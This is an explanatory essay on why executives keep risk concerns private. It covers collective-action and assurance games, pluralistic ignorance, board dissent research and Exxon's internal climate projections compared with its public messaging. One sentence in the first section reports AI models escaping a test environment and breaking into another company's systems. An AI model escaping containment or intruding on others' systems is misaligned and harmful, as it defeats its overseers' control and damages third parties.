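# Why industry leaders voice concerns privately but not publicly, and what breaks the silence

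## Why a worried executive may stay quiet: the main explanations

Leaders of large organisations usually know more than outsiders about the dangers of what they are doing, but they do not always say in public what they say in confidence. A *private concern* is a belief about risk that a leader states in confidence, in internal papers or in an anonymous poll, but not on the public record. Gaps between what leaders say privately and publicly have appeared in corporate boardrooms, in the oil industry, among bankers before the 2008 crash and among the heads of AI companies. They matter because regulators, investors and voters must mostly judge an industry by what its leaders say openly.

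A leader may hide a doubt to keep followers. A revolutionary who admits that he expects to lose, for example, will not keep many. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the movement against the Shah of Iran, was telling the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but he told his close associates that the Shah would put the revolt down. As late as December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out in April. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the episode to make a different point, that even insiders can badly misjudge a revolution.

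### Five explanations

Executives may stay quiet to keep the support of shareholders, staff and customers, but they may also have other reasons. Five explanations cover most of the possible reasons. Several can apply to the same person at once, but each would leave different evidence.

One explanation is a *collective-action problem*. All firms would gain if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. An executive who warns about her own product loses customers, recruits and capital to rivals that kept quiet, and the product reaches the market anyway. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, publicly described a similar bind during the 2007 lending boom. Fortune (2026) reported the same reasoning from the AI industry in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Experts said the industry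 was appealing to government because a company that slowed down alone would cede ground to less cautious rivals. If this explanation is right, we should expect executives to know that their rivals are worried too, since it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. We should also expect them to ask for a rule that binds every firm, and to change course once they have one.

Perhaps, though, the executives have misread one another. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many members of a group hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others share it. To show it, a researcher must ask the same people, in confidence, what they believe and what they think the others believe (their *second-order beliefs*). James Westphal and Michael Bednar collected both from corporate directors. A gap between the two shows pluralistic ignorance, but to show that it caused the silence, one would also want to see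 people speak up after learning how many others share their view.

Fear of punishment can keep executives quiet even when they judge their colleagues' views correctly. Investors can sell their shares or remove the chief executive, an employer can dismiss a manager and cancel unvested stock, plaintiffs can use a candid remark in court as proof that the company knew, and a government can withhold contracts. If this fear explains the silence, retired executives should speak more freely than serving ones, and serving ones should speak more freely after a change in the law protects them. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named the fear of an industry blacklist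 and 40% the fear of losing equity. The survey is weak evidence about executives because it covered workers and was run by a marketing agency.

A firm may also benefit from concealment, by selling more, borrowing more cheaply or escaping regulation for as long as outsiders do not know what it knows. This can look like fear of punishment, but if punishment were ruled out, a frightened executive would be glad for the risk to become known, while one who profits from concealment would still want it hidden. Evidence of this motive would include internal papers that record the risk while the firm spends money casting doubt on it, and lobbying against any rule that would make all firms disclose. Such lobbying distinguishes self-interested concealment from a collective-action problem, in which the firm would welcome the rule.

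Sometimes the executive has no real private concern. She believes what she says in public, and a worried remark at dinner was politeness towards a worried guest. If so, budgets, insurance and her own investments would contain no hedge against the risk. In a milder case, the executive is concerned but has already said so publicly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column on the American news site, reported that its writers ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen. The same people raise it publicly "in more careful ways", and five of them had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons a month earlier, so their private and public statements differ mostly in tone.

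### Two firms deciding whether to speak

Whether a poll or a legal protection would help depends on which explanation holds, as a simple example shows. Two firms share a private concern, and each must decide whether to speak without knowing what the other will do. If both speak, each gets a payoff of 3, because a joint warning may bring a sensible rule for everyone. If both stay silent, each gets 1. A firm that speaks alone gets 0, because it takes all the bad publicity and achieves nothing.

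The remaining payoff is that of a firm that stays silent while the other speaks. Suppose it is 2, because the silent firm avoids the worst of the trouble but looks evasive. The firms are then in an *assurance game*, in which each is willing to act if confident enough that the others will too. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms points out that both outcomes are stable, since each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so the rational choice depends on what each believes about the other. If the silent firm instead gets 4, because it picks up the customers the speaker has frightened away, the game is the collective-action version, better known as the prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then does better by staying silent whatever the other does, even though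 both would be better off if both spoke.

Let p be the probability that a firm assigns to the other firm speaking. A firm that speaks gets 3 if the other also speaks and nothing otherwise, so it gets 3p on average. In the assurance game, a firm that stays silent gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p on average, so speaking is better when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2. In the collective-action version, a silent firm gets 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, so silence is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

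Suppose that each firm puts the chance that the other will speak at 0.3, and that an anonymous poll of the industry then persuades both that it is 0.8. In the assurance game, the firms cross the threshold and speak. In the collective-action version, they stay silent even though they are much more hopeful about each other. A *safe harbour*, a rule or promise that a specified act of speaking will not bring punishment, changes the lone speaker's payoff instead. If it raises that payoff from 0 to 0.5, speaking brings 0.5 + 2.5p, which in the assurance game exceeds 1 + p when p > 1/3.

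| Average payoff | Speak, p = 0.3 | Stay silent, p = 0.3 | Speak, p = 0.8 | Stay silent, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Assurance game with safe harbour | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Collective-action version | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Collective-action version with safe harbour | 1.25 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

With the safe harbour in place, a firm at p = 0.3 is nearly indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so modest good news would be enough to make it speak. That would not work in the collective-action version, where a lone speaker would need a payoff above 1/(1 − p), or about 1.43 at p = 0.3. This is more than firms get from joint silence, so protecting speakers would not be enough and someone would have to pay them to speak. Alternatively, a penalty could cut the payoff for staying silent while the other firm speaks from 4 to 2.5. This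 would create an assurance game, in which a firm does better by speaking once p exceeds 2/3.

The example leaves out the possibility that a worried firm may well stay quiet. A poll measures how many executives are worried, while p is the chance that the other firm will speak. So a poll raises p by less than it raises the estimate of concern, unless each firm also expects the other to act on the results.

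### How a group misreads itself

The idea that people can be collectively wrong about their own opinions is about a century old. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". The phrase "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in 1931, in a book Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz, though writers often credit it to the 1924 book. Katz had surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members did not personally object to admitting students from racial minorities, but consistently voted to keep them out. Those who favoured admitting them believed they were in the minority. In 1938 Katz and Richard Schanck reported the best-known case of such a misperception being corrected. They wrote that supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol,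 had tried to suppress straw polls on the subject, and that support collapsed "like a punctured balloon" once somebody took a proper count.

Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others in their group think, can arise in two ways. In a large group, people see only some of the other members, who may be unrepresentative. In several studies, prison guards overestimated their colleagues' hostility to inmates, partly because the harshest guards had appointed themselves spokesmen. Executives who learn about their industry mainly through its trade association could make the same mistake. In a small group, everyone can see everyone else, but people misread each other's behavior. Bystanders at an emergency try to look calm while deciding what to do, and each assumes that the others look calm because they aren't worried. Confused students don't raise their hands, and each concludes from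 the lack of questions that everyone else followed the lecture. Executives in a boardroom would probably misread each other in this second way.

Miller also describes an *illusion of transparency*, the tendency to overestimate how much of one's inner state others can see. People who try to signal disapproval without making a scene think they have been clearer than they have, and managers overestimate how clear their negative feedback is, but not how clear their praise is. An executive who puts a guarded sentence about risk into a speech may sincerely believe that she has spoken out, while her peers, who have used similar sentences themselves, hear only the usual caution.

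Researchers disagree about how to measure pluralistic ignorance and what to count as an example of it. Miller defines it as the difference between what the members of a group think, on average, and what they suppose, on average, that the group thinks. He distinguishes it from *false consensus*, people's tendency to assume that others resemble them, which appears as a correlation between a person's own view and their estimate of everyone else's. The same data can show both. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman wanted to reserve the term "pluralistic ignorance" for people who correctly perceive misleading information. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White, by contrast, excluded errors that come from a small and biased sample and counted only cases where people see others behave just as they do, yet conclude that those others feel the opposite way. Miller thinks that trying to explain both kinds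 with a single theory is probably misguided.

Research on pluralistic ignorance has grown quickly. Sargent and Newman (2021), in *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology*, counted more than 60 empirical articles published since psychology's previous review of the subject, over 20 years earlier. A later preprint, *Sources of Pluralistic Ignorance*, still finds little systematic work on what causes the misperceptions.

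*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the apparent gap between perceived and actual opinion depends on the choice of measure. The researchers asked 3,653 people in 11 countries to estimate how many of their compatriots held various beliefs about the climate, and compared the answers with an earlier representative poll. People underestimated the share who think humans are at least partly responsible, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. But when the researchers counted "mainly human-caused" and "partly human-caused" separately, people in four countries overestimated the first group, in China by 17 points. People also tend to underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones whatever they are estimating, so some shortfall is to be expected wherever the real majority is very large. Measurement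 is harder still among industry leaders, because in an industry of half a dozen firms, one more frank answer can turn a supposed minority into a majority.

### From two firms to many

Executives who each read a poll alone may still all stay silent, because they may not know whether the others have read it. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) illustrates this with two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both to get off for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If one does not know whether the other heard, he stays on the bus. He may stay even if he saw her look up, because she may not know that he heard too. They need the invitation to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

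The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge, where each person knows a fact, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it, and so on. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late and think that nobody else does, until one of them says so aloud. Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and widely watched broadcasts also create common knowledge, and that this is why censors come down hardest on public communication. A dozen confidential conversations could therefore leave chief executives well informed but still not ready to act, while one statement signed by all of them might be enough.

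In a group of more than two people, the exact mix of caution begins to matter. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. His example was a crowd of a hundred people who might riot, but the same reasoning applies to ten executives deciding whether to speak publicly. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The executive with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. This is called a *threshold cascade*. If the second executive's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still speaks, but the other nine stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first.

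The average threshold in the group has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. Under Granovetter's general rule, the share of people acting in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share acting now. The process stops when the share acting no longer changes from one round to the next. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. An outsider who saw one executive speak and nine keep quiet would probably conclude that the speaker was an eccentric in a confident industry, although the group is almost identical to one in which all ten speak.

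The stalled group can also start speaking without anyone lowering their threshold. If the two executives with threshold 2 agree to sign a statement together with the one who was going to speak anyway, each of the pair has the two companions they need. Their three signatures then satisfy the executive with threshold 3, and the chain continues to the end. A *coordinated statement*, one text that several people or firms sign and publish together, can work in this way, as can a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act if named others do the same. Neither helps with people whose threshold cannot be met. Granovetter allows for people who will not join under any circumstances, and a firm in the collective-action version of the two-firm example is in that position.

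In Kuran's model, two considerations set a person's threshold. People gain or lose reputation by the position they take in public, and the reward for backing a side grows with the number who already back it. They also lose integrity when their public position differs from their private one, which Kuran defines as the vote they would cast in a secret ballot. He uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view one does not hold because one expects social or commercial harm. As the opposition appears to grow, the reputational reward for hiding shrinks, and those with the strongest hidden discontent come out first. Each new defector makes the opposition look larger to the rest, so a government that seemed unshakeable can fall after a trivial event.

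Kuran's model fits a crowd better than an industry because it assumes that each person has a negligible influence on the outcome and so considers only their own reputation and conscience. But one sentence from the head of a bank or of a *frontier lab*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, can move share prices or start an inquiry. That influence gives them reason both to speak and to be careful.

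Kuran's argument also gives a reason to be cautious about executives' memories. When a revolution succeeds, people reveal grievances they had hidden, so the revolution looks inevitable and historians overestimate what those involved could have known. Similarly, after a financial crash or an industrial disaster, it becomes respectable to have had doubts, and many people will recall having had them, accurately or not. An email written before the event is therefore better evidence of private doubt than later interviews.

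### Speaking and slowing down

Most of these explanations concern speaking out, but the decision that usually matters more is whether to lend less, drill less or build more slowly, and it may not have the same structure. Speaking out is an assurance game, because once several rivals have voiced a worry, another chief executive risks little by agreeing and may look evasive if she does not. Slowing down is a collective-action problem, because a company that does so while its rivals carry on loses market share no matter how many of them are worried.

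Ordinary citizens show some of the same split. Geiger and colleagues told half of their participants what proportion of their compatriots accept that humans contribute to climate change. Among those who accepted it themselves, willingness to voice an opinion rose by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Their willingness to change their own way of life and their support for government action did not change. A follow-up in Brazil found that the message raised people's estimates of the consensus by about 11 points, so it probably changed what people believed about others without making them more willing to act. Miller gives two possible reasons. A person who learns that most people agree with her may still fear the one who will rebuke her, and a person who fears being the only one to make a sacrifice needs to know what others will do.

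AI companies had reached this position by September 2026. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the industry's most powerful executives issued a series of statements that month calling for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) observed that the same leaders were still trying to win the race.

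Such appeals are hard to interpret, because in both versions of the two-firm example a firm gains when the other slows down. If "speak" is read as "slow down" and "stay silent" as "carry on", a firm that carries on gets 1 if its rival does the same, and 2 or 4, depending on the version, if the rival slows down. So a company has reason to call for restraint whether or not it would show any itself, and the call alone is close to *cheap talk*, a statement that carries no penalty and no commitment. A company that would really slow down if its rivals did can set itself apart by signing terms that bind it as soon as they sign too.

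## Corporate directors who doubt the strategy

Some of the usual reasons for keeping quiet hardly apply in a company's boardroom. Board meetings are private, so a director can criticise the strategy there without alarming customers or informing rivals. Most directors of large American companies are *outside directors*, who hold no management job at the company and are supposed to judge its strategy and its chief executive independently. If they still hide their doubts from one another, competition between firms is unlikely to be the reason.

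James Westphal and Michael Bednar, then at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed outside directors of more than 200 mid-sized public companies for an article in *Administrative Science Quarterly* (June 2005). They asked the directors about their own concerns about strategy and how concerned they thought the other directors were. Jennifer Holloway reported in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (2005) that when a company was doing badly, outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if nobody else on the board was voicing any. Each had probably mistaken the others' calm for confidence in the strategy. The remaining directors then held back too, and the board persisted with the poor strategy.

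Holloway's example is PEERS, a small Denver charity that was campaigning in the mid-1990s to legalise needle exchange, which can slow the spread of HIV among people who inject drugs. When the city council refused, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice-president, sat through months of meetings about how to do it. Because nobody else objected, she believed she was the only one with misgivings. When she finally spoke, several others quickly agreed with her. This is consistent with each of them having wrongly believed they were alone, although they may also have dreaded a quarrel with the outspoken member. That fear would have been reasonable, since the turmoil that followed was the beginning of the end for PEERS.

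Westphal and Bednar found that pluralistic ignorance was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with one another and differed in gender, education and career. Benoît Monin, a social psychologist at Stanford, found this the most thought-provoking result, because people usually blame a board's silence on directors being too close. A plausible reason for the result is that friends can ask each other privately what they think, while near-strangers can only read each other's expressions in meetings. But friends also dislike embarrassing each other. Monin and the two researchers agreed that social ties can either encourage directors to voice doubts or discourage them, and that nobody had yet worked out when each happens.

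### What the survey can and cannot show

A survey of this kind depends on directors' descriptions of their own worries, and a director of a struggling company has good reason to remember being worried. If he exaggerates his own concern but accurately reports his impression of his colleagues' concern, the survey will show a gap between real and perceived concern even if no one misjudged anyone. Response rates also matter, because researchers can compare a board's real concern with its members' impressions of it only if several members reply, and those who feel strongly about a failing strategy may be the most willing to do so.

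The order of events is also uncertain. In Westphal and Bednar's account, directors misjudge their colleagues' views and so stay silent, which keeps the strategy in place. But a director who said nothing through two bad years may later decide that his colleagues were content, because that excuses his silence. Some strategies also last because they need time to work, and directors who know this may look calm for good reason. Comparing companies cannot fully settle these questions, even after adjusting for size and past results.

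Stock-market analysts are a useful second case because researchers can see their public views in the profit forecasts and recommendations they publish. In *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others*, Zhu and Westphal (2011) studied how analysts react when a company adopts a plan to buy back its own shares. They argue that analysts underestimate how many of their peers doubt that such plans are a good sign for a company's prospects, and so issue more favourable forecasts and recommendations than their private views would justify. Analysts who often talk to other analysts should make this mistake less, much as friendships seem to help on boards.

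Analysts don't meet as a board does, so they probably infer what their peers think from published recommendations, which the same misjudgement has already made too favourable. They may also have other reasons to rate a company favourably, such as keeping access to its managers.

### When dissent looks incompetent or disloyal

Directors might also conform without misjudging their colleagues. In Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver's *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), a study of American boards, 49% of directors said they felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. A main reason was that they did not want to look incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. The economics paper *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) cites this figure alongside interviews with directors. One who had approved a controversial loan explained that "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree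 with people you respect". Another criticised the president's press releases at a board meeting, and the company then left him out of its proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders to vote on directors. He advised never questioning the president without being sure of the other directors' support. In October 1995, Apple's finance chief, Joseph Graziano, attacked chief executive Michael Spindler's strategy at a board meeting. The board didn't back him, and he had to resign.

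These stories don't show that the directors judged their colleagues correctly. The director who approved the loan said the people he respected thought it was fine, but he may have been wrong about what they thought. A director who avoids a "minority stand" is likewise only assuming that he is in the minority.

Malenko gives several reasons why even a sensible board might think less of a lone dissenter. Well-informed people tend to reach similar conclusions, while badly informed people make different mistakes, so colleagues will suspect the dissenter is badly informed. If he offers no proof, they may instead suspect a private interest or a grudge and expect him to keep opposing management without good cause, which gives the chief executive and the other directors a reason to get rid of him. Outsiders who hear of the split may conclude that he is bad at persuading people. A director who foresees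 this may vote with the majority even when he is fairly sure it is wrong.

### A model of directors who hold back

In Malenko's model, each of N directors knows one fact that bears on a decision, such as how much to pay for another company. A director's x is the amount by which his fact should change the price. The right change is the sum of all the directors' x's, so nobody can work it out alone. Each director first decides whether to explain what he knows, which takes effort c, and then backs a price. The board adopts each director's price with probability 1/N. Every director wants the company to pay the right price, but also dislikes backing a price far from the average of the others, and r measures the strength of that dislike.

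If directors don't share their reasons, a director on a board of N whose own information supports a change of x will back only x/(1 + Nr), where r measures how much he dislikes standing apart. His choice decides the matter only one time in N, but he always bears the discomfort of standing apart. On a board of ten with r = 0.1, he gives his own information half the weight it deserves. Suppose each of the ten knows a different reason to cut the price by $2 million. The right cut is $20 million, but each director backs a cut of $1 million. Most of the shortfall comes from not pooling what they know, because even directors who didn't care about standing apart would have backed only $2 million each.

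When directors can explain themselves, each does so if his x, whether positive or negative, is larger in size than

d = √(c / (1 − 1/(N(1 + Nr)))).

A stronger wish to conform lowers this threshold, because a director who knows he won't vote according to his doubts has more reason to persuade his colleagues beforehand. The table applies Malenko's formulas to a board of ten, with the cost of explaining set at 1 and each director's x equally likely to fall anywhere within a wide range.

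| Wish to conform (r) | Weight a director gives to a doubt he has not explained | Smallest doubt worth explaining (d) | Expected loss to the company (r = 0 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.054 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.026 | 94.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.013 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.005 | 94.5 |

The wish to conform changes how directors vote much more than how readily they speak. The company still gains a little, because the extra facts directors share are the most important of those they would otherwise have withheld. In a later summary of the work, Malenko uses this result to explain why boards usually vote openly. A director who doubts a merger can simply vote against it in a secret ballot, but before an open vote he needs to win allies by explaining his doubts. The gain disappears if explaining takes so much effort that nobody would do it anyway.

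Once a director has explained his doubts, everyone in the model gives them full weight, and the wish to conform no longer distorts anything. The model therefore doesn't cover directors who stay silent even though they all know of each other's doubts. It also doesn't cover pluralistic ignorance, because its directors are uncertain about one another but not systematically wrong. When a colleague says nothing, they assume that his information wouldn't change much, and on average they are right. If several directors have the same doubt, Malenko expects a different problem, in which each waits for someone else to go to the trouble of raising it.

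### Telling the explanations apart

Engbers, Khapova and van de Loo (2024), in *Unsaid known in the boardroom*, describe the case that Malenko's model leaves out. Their "unsaid known" is something everyone on a board recognises but nobody mentions, because raising it seems to risk conflict or reprisal. They contrast it with the *spiral of silence*, in which people keep quiet because they think they are in a minority. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often unsaid knowns occur. The researchers also criticise the use of surveys to study boards, because directors answer after the event and may not know why they behaved as they did.

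A good survey could help to distinguish the three accounts. If pluralistic ignorance is at work, directors will underestimate their colleagues' concern, and will be most silent where they underestimate it most. In Malenko's model, their estimates are right on average, and silence depends on how difficult it is to speak. If directors know that they share the concern but leave it unsaid, their estimates will be accurate. Westphal and Bednar found that directors did underestimate their colleagues' concern, which supports pluralistic ignorance to the extent that one trusts directors' accounts of their own worries. Their finding about friendship supports it less, because friends can talk more easily, so Malenko's model also predicts that they will share more.

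An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could anonymously count how many directors on a board doubt the strategy and announce the total at the start of a meeting. Directors who had kept quiet because they wrongly thought they were alone should then speak up, while those who feared punishment should stay quiet if the chief executive can punish several critics as easily as one. A secret ballot would not separate the two groups, since both would feel free to vote no.

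Research since 2005 has confirmed that directors hold back, but much of it suggests they do so out of fear. In a survey of American directors in PwC's *The collegiality conundrum* (2019), 43% said it was difficult to voice dissent on at least one topic. The figure was 57% on boards that the chief executive chaired, and 41% on boards with a non-executive chair or a lead independent director. *Behavioral Psychology Might Explain What's Holding Boards Back* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) gives later PwC figures of 43% with an executive chair and 35% without. Mistaken beliefs about colleagues don't obviously explain this difference, although a dominant chair might also stop directors from finding out what the others think. PwC asked directors about their own experience, so its figures don't show whether they misjudged one another.

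PwC's 43% and the 49% from 1989 come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether much has changed. Lorsch, looking back 25 years later, thought that boards had improved significantly. One change came in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require regular meetings of outside directors without managers. Before then, a director who called such a meeting was signalling that something was wrong, and might suffer for it if the chief executive found out. The requirement doesn't seem to have made directors frank about each other. In PwC's 2019 survey, 49% thought that at least one member of their board should go, yet only 406 independent directors had left the boards of S&P 500 companies in 2018, fewer than one per board.

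For *Too Unsafe to Monitor*, Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues filmed seven board meetings at five Australian financial institutions and found 16 substantial disagreements with the chief executive. Some chairs calmed things down and asked every director for a view, while others joined the argument or said nothing. On some boards, disagreements often ended without a decision. The researchers then surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. Directors who disagreed with the chief executive tended to scrutinise him less, but a chair who invited contributions weakened this effect by making it feel safer to speak. The researchers describe the danger as coming largely from fellow directors, who may react badly to a contrary view. All five Australian companies had asked for a review of their boards, so they were probably more open to criticism than most.

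A failing strategy can also survive because the chief executive hears too much agreement. *Set up for a Fall* (2018), which uses survey data from American chief executives, managers and directors between 2001 and 2007, links flattering and agreeing with the chief executive to a failure to change strategy after poor results. Some of those who agree may be hiding doubts, but here the strategy continues because the chief executive is overconfident, which could happen even if the directors knew exactly what one another thought.

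Westphal suggests teaching directors about pluralistic ignorance, appointing a devil's advocate, or having directors write down the pros and cons of a strategy anonymously for a leader to read out. In 2026 NACD, an association of American company directors, was still recommending that directors take turns challenging settled assumptions. A devil's advocate is protected because everyone knows he is playing a part, but for the same reason the others don't learn how many of them agree with him. Anonymous notes also protect the writers, and reading them aloud shows all the directors at the same time how widespread the doubts are.

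## Exxon and the oil companies on climate change

Researchers mostly learn about directors' private doubts from surveys, but in the oil industry people wrote their worries down at the time. In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed it a graph projecting that burning fossil fuels would make the Earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 Exxon's research arm prepared a longer briefing for management, marked proprietary. It warned that the company had to consider some "potentially catastrophic events", such as a melting of the Antarctic ice sheet that would raise the sea by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington.

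### How good Exxon's forecasts were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), tested the company's forecasts against the warming that followed. They began with 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists. They kept the 12 that projected both temperature and its drivers over time, including at least the concentration of carbon dioxide. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were scientific papers from 1985 to 2003. Some gave high, central and low cases, so the 12 documents contained 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections, usually with academic partners, and had copied the other four from outside papers.

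A projection can miss because the modeller misjudged the climate or because he misjudged how much fuel the world would burn. The researchers therefore scored each one in two ways, from its year of publication to 2019 or to its last year if that came sooner. One score compared the projected and observed warming per decade. The other compared the warming with what had caused it:

response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

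Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the increase that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the researchers calculated ΔF as 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀), where C₀ and C₁ are the concentrations at the start and end. For example, if carbon dioxide rose from 340 to 410 parts per million in a model, ΔF was about 1.0. If the model projected 0.6°C of warming, its response was about 2.2°C per doubling. The researchers called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

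Ten of the 16 projections passed the test for warming per decade, and 12 passed the test for response. The published range is 63 to 83% because one can count each projection separately or count each graph or table as one case. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.15°C, it would score roughly 75%. The company's 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the measure. The academic models averaged 69%. The best central forecast came from a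 1985 book chapter by the physicist Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, which scored 99% on warming per decade. The worst was the earliest, from 1977, which projected too much warming.

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the managers who received it believed it, since in 1982 they couldn't know which forecasts would turn out well. The error margins are better evidence of what managers had been told. Company scientists put an uncertainty of about 21% on their projections, against 16% in the academic ones, and neither range included zero warming. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, announced the detection in 1995.

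In public, Exxon's chief executives described climate projections as unreliable. Lee Raymond said in 1999 that they rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. On the company's own 1982 graph, the difference in warming was 1.3°C.

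Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil shares. Their stake in the issue matters less here than it would in a survey, because anyone can repeat the calculation using public documents and temperature records.

### What newspaper readers saw

Six years earlier, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared the company's private and public statements. They read 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", columns that Mobil (ExxonMobil after its 1999 merger with Exxon) paid to place on the opinion page of the New York Times. They coded whether each document acknowledged that global warming was real and human-caused, expressed doubt about it, did both or took no position.

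| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Twenty-one of the 26 advertorials that took a position expressed doubt. Nine of those 21 appeared in 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set limits on rich countries' emissions.

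The 80% figure for internal documents depends on which doubts count as reasonable. The researchers excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether people were the cause up to 1995, the years the IPCC first reached those conclusions. Without that allowance, only three of the 18 internal documents plainly acknowledge human-caused warming, 11 mix acknowledgement with doubt, and four express only doubt. Exxon's managers in the early 1980s were therefore reading that warming was likely, that its size was uncertain and that nobody could yet detect it. All but two of the internal documents predate 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Exxon could have honestly changed its mind in that time, although the evidence was getting stronger and most of the papers its own scientists published acknowledged this.

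ExxonMobil's spokesman, Scott Silvestri, called the study "inaccurate and preposterous", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study says ExxonMobil misled public about dangers of climate change*. Vijay Swarup, a vice-president, replied more fully in 2020 in the journal that had published the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the researchers had blamed Exxon for statements Mobil made before the merger, and that they had read only a small share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace.

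Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University. Her main objection, reported in Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, was that the people who coded the documents should not have known what the study was meant to find. The investigators did much of the coding themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that of course Exxon had misled the public.

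The objection about the merger had some force in 2017, because Mobil had bought the early advertorials and Exxon had written the memos, so the contrast between them did not show one company contradicting itself. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers this by citing a 1983 Mobil status report. Mobil staff wrote in the report that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3 to 6°F and raise the sea by 15 to 20 feet. They were uncertain how severe the effects would be, but they recognized that "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use might be established" if the public became alarmed. So Mobil too had access to the science before it paid for advertorials casting doubt on it, though much less has been published about what its managers read than about what Exxon's managers read.

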